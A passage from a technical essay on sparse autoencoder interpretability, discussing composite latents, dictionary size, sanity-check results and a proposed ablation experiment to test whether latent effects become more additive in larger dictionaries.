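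The experimenter has a problem when switching off a composite while its parts stay on produces a state that no input produces. If absorption has already switched off the latents for the parts, this problem goes away, but to remove "blue" from a network's activity the experimenter must now find every composite that contains it. The 15-latent dictionary for coloured shapes has the lowest breadth for a reader but the most of these unnatural states for an experimenter, and a single figure for complexity would hide that conflict.

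### Three views of the finest latents

Whether a composite is worth including depends partly on whether the network itself uses the combination. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Methods that analyze one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

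This distinction also supplies the best argument for composites, though people usually cite it against them. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one commenter suggested that an analyst could notice from the activations alone that a space splits into colour and shape. The reply was that the split may be present without the model using it, in which case the composites could be the right match for the model's features. Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents for pairs of final digits are an example of combinations that a model uses. A dictionary with latents only for single digits would look more elementary but would miss a step of the computation. This argument is limited because such evidence exists for only a small number of latents, and large dictionaries have millions.

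The opposing view is that composites are products of the training objective. Its strongest evidence is Dorrell's proof that the L1 objective favours one latent for each ray of data, whatever network the data came from. If an objective would produce composites from any network, finding them in a particular network is weak evidence about how that network works. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also reports that, with everything else equal, adding latents reduces the overlap between dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point. If the finest latents were the network's units, one would hope that larger dictionaries overlapped more. The result isn't decisive, because two runs could each find a different selection of real features if the network has far more rare features than the dictionary has room for. Overlap also depended on the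 autoencoder's design, and was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is more damaging, but to both sides. On synthetic data, autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, the experimenters fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. So a latent that is easy to label and useful for editing may still not be a unit of the network. This weakens much of the usual evidence for fine latents, and equally for the broad latents that are supposed to be their parts.

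Leask and colleagues doubt that a dictionary of any size will provide one set of units for every purpose, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. The coloured shapes example supports this, since no dictionary in the table was best for all the questions. A reader of *Interpretability as Compression* suggested that one autoencoder might give the lower error when few bits are available and another when many are. Which dictionary is better would then depend on the accuracy required. One of the paper's authors replied that they would still prefer a single dictionary, perhaps with a hierarchy inside it, and suspected that people want several sizes partly because they have come to accept needless splitting.

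Choosing by task is sensible when somebody can state the task and check the result. It helps much less with the original hope of ruling out deception, because nobody knows beforehand which combination will matter.

### The missing measurement

An experiment could settle part of this question by removing latents individually and together, in dictionaries of different sizes, and checking whether the combined effect is closer to the sum of the individual effects in larger dictionaries. Several published studies come close, but none appears to have done this.

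*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) removed latents one at a time and measured how widely each removal's effect spread across the model's predictions. The effects were more concentrated in autoencoders with more active latents, until the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions. Single removals can't reveal interactions. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied joint removals in a model trained on the gene activity of cells. In 20 pairs of latents from shared biological pathways, the joint effect was typically 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects, and it never exceeded the sum. In the eight triplets tested, the joint effect was an even smaller fraction of the sum. These experiments don't compare dictionary sizes.

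*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* has the most suitable method, fitting an additive model to the effects of removing random subsets of latents. It compares six autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-3 1B but doesn't arrange them by size. It finds that reconstruction error hardly predicts how well an additive model picks out the best combination of latents, while the share of variation that the additive model misses does predict it, with correlations of about 0.2. So even if larger dictionaries reconstruct better, one can't infer that their effects are more additive.

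Its other results can help design the missing experiment, which must use the same layer for every dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires copying a name, the additive model left 30% of the variation unexplained at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. Random directions showed a similar decline with depth in other models, so much of the decline probably occurs because fewer layers remain to create interactions. A difference between dictionaries would therefore be easier to detect at an early layer.

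The share that the additive model missed also rose with the number of latents removed, from 4.6% with six to 8.7% with 20 on the number-comparison task. Taking the 16 most active latents from each dictionary would therefore be a poor comparison, because 16 composites may cover more of the activation than 16 simple latents. It would be better to compare groups of latents that cover similar content. The stitching method of Leask and colleagues already links groups of latents in a small dictionary to the groups that replace them in a larger one. An experimenter could choose linked groups whose complete removal changes the activation vector by nearly the same amount in the same direction, then remove subsets of each.

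The behaviours should include some known to need a combination, such as the effect of "not" on sentiment or the last digit of a sum, and some that don't. Each dictionary size needs several training runs, because different random starts disagree, and rotated directions as a control. The experimenter should also report subsets that leave a natural state separately from those that don't, since a dictionary with both composites and their parts will produce more of the second kind.

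Testing pairs alone would not be enough. In the GPT-2 circuit that *Conditional Co-Ablation* examined, removing the primary and backup attention heads together had 4.6 times the effect of removing the primary heads alone. If latents have similar backups, removing one or two at a time will make them all look unimportant, so the experiment also has to remove whole groups. It has to average over many prompts as well. In the additive-model study, the estimate of the missed share typically varied by about 14% between fresh draws of subsets for the same prompt.

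If composites absorb interactions that the network uses, the share missed by the additive model should fall as the dictionary grows, but only for behaviours whose combinations have gained latents. If composites merely reflect which features occur together, the share should stay level while breadth increases. The same data would test whether complexity is conserved in bits. For 16 latents, an additive model has 17 coefficients and a model with all the pairs has 137. If a larger dictionary lets the additive model predict as well as the pairwise one did before, it removes the need for 120 coefficients, or 960 bits per prompt at 8 bits each. Complexity is conserved only if the extra latents add exactly as many bits as are removed at every dictionary size, and neither the training objective nor the counting argument gives a reason to expect this.
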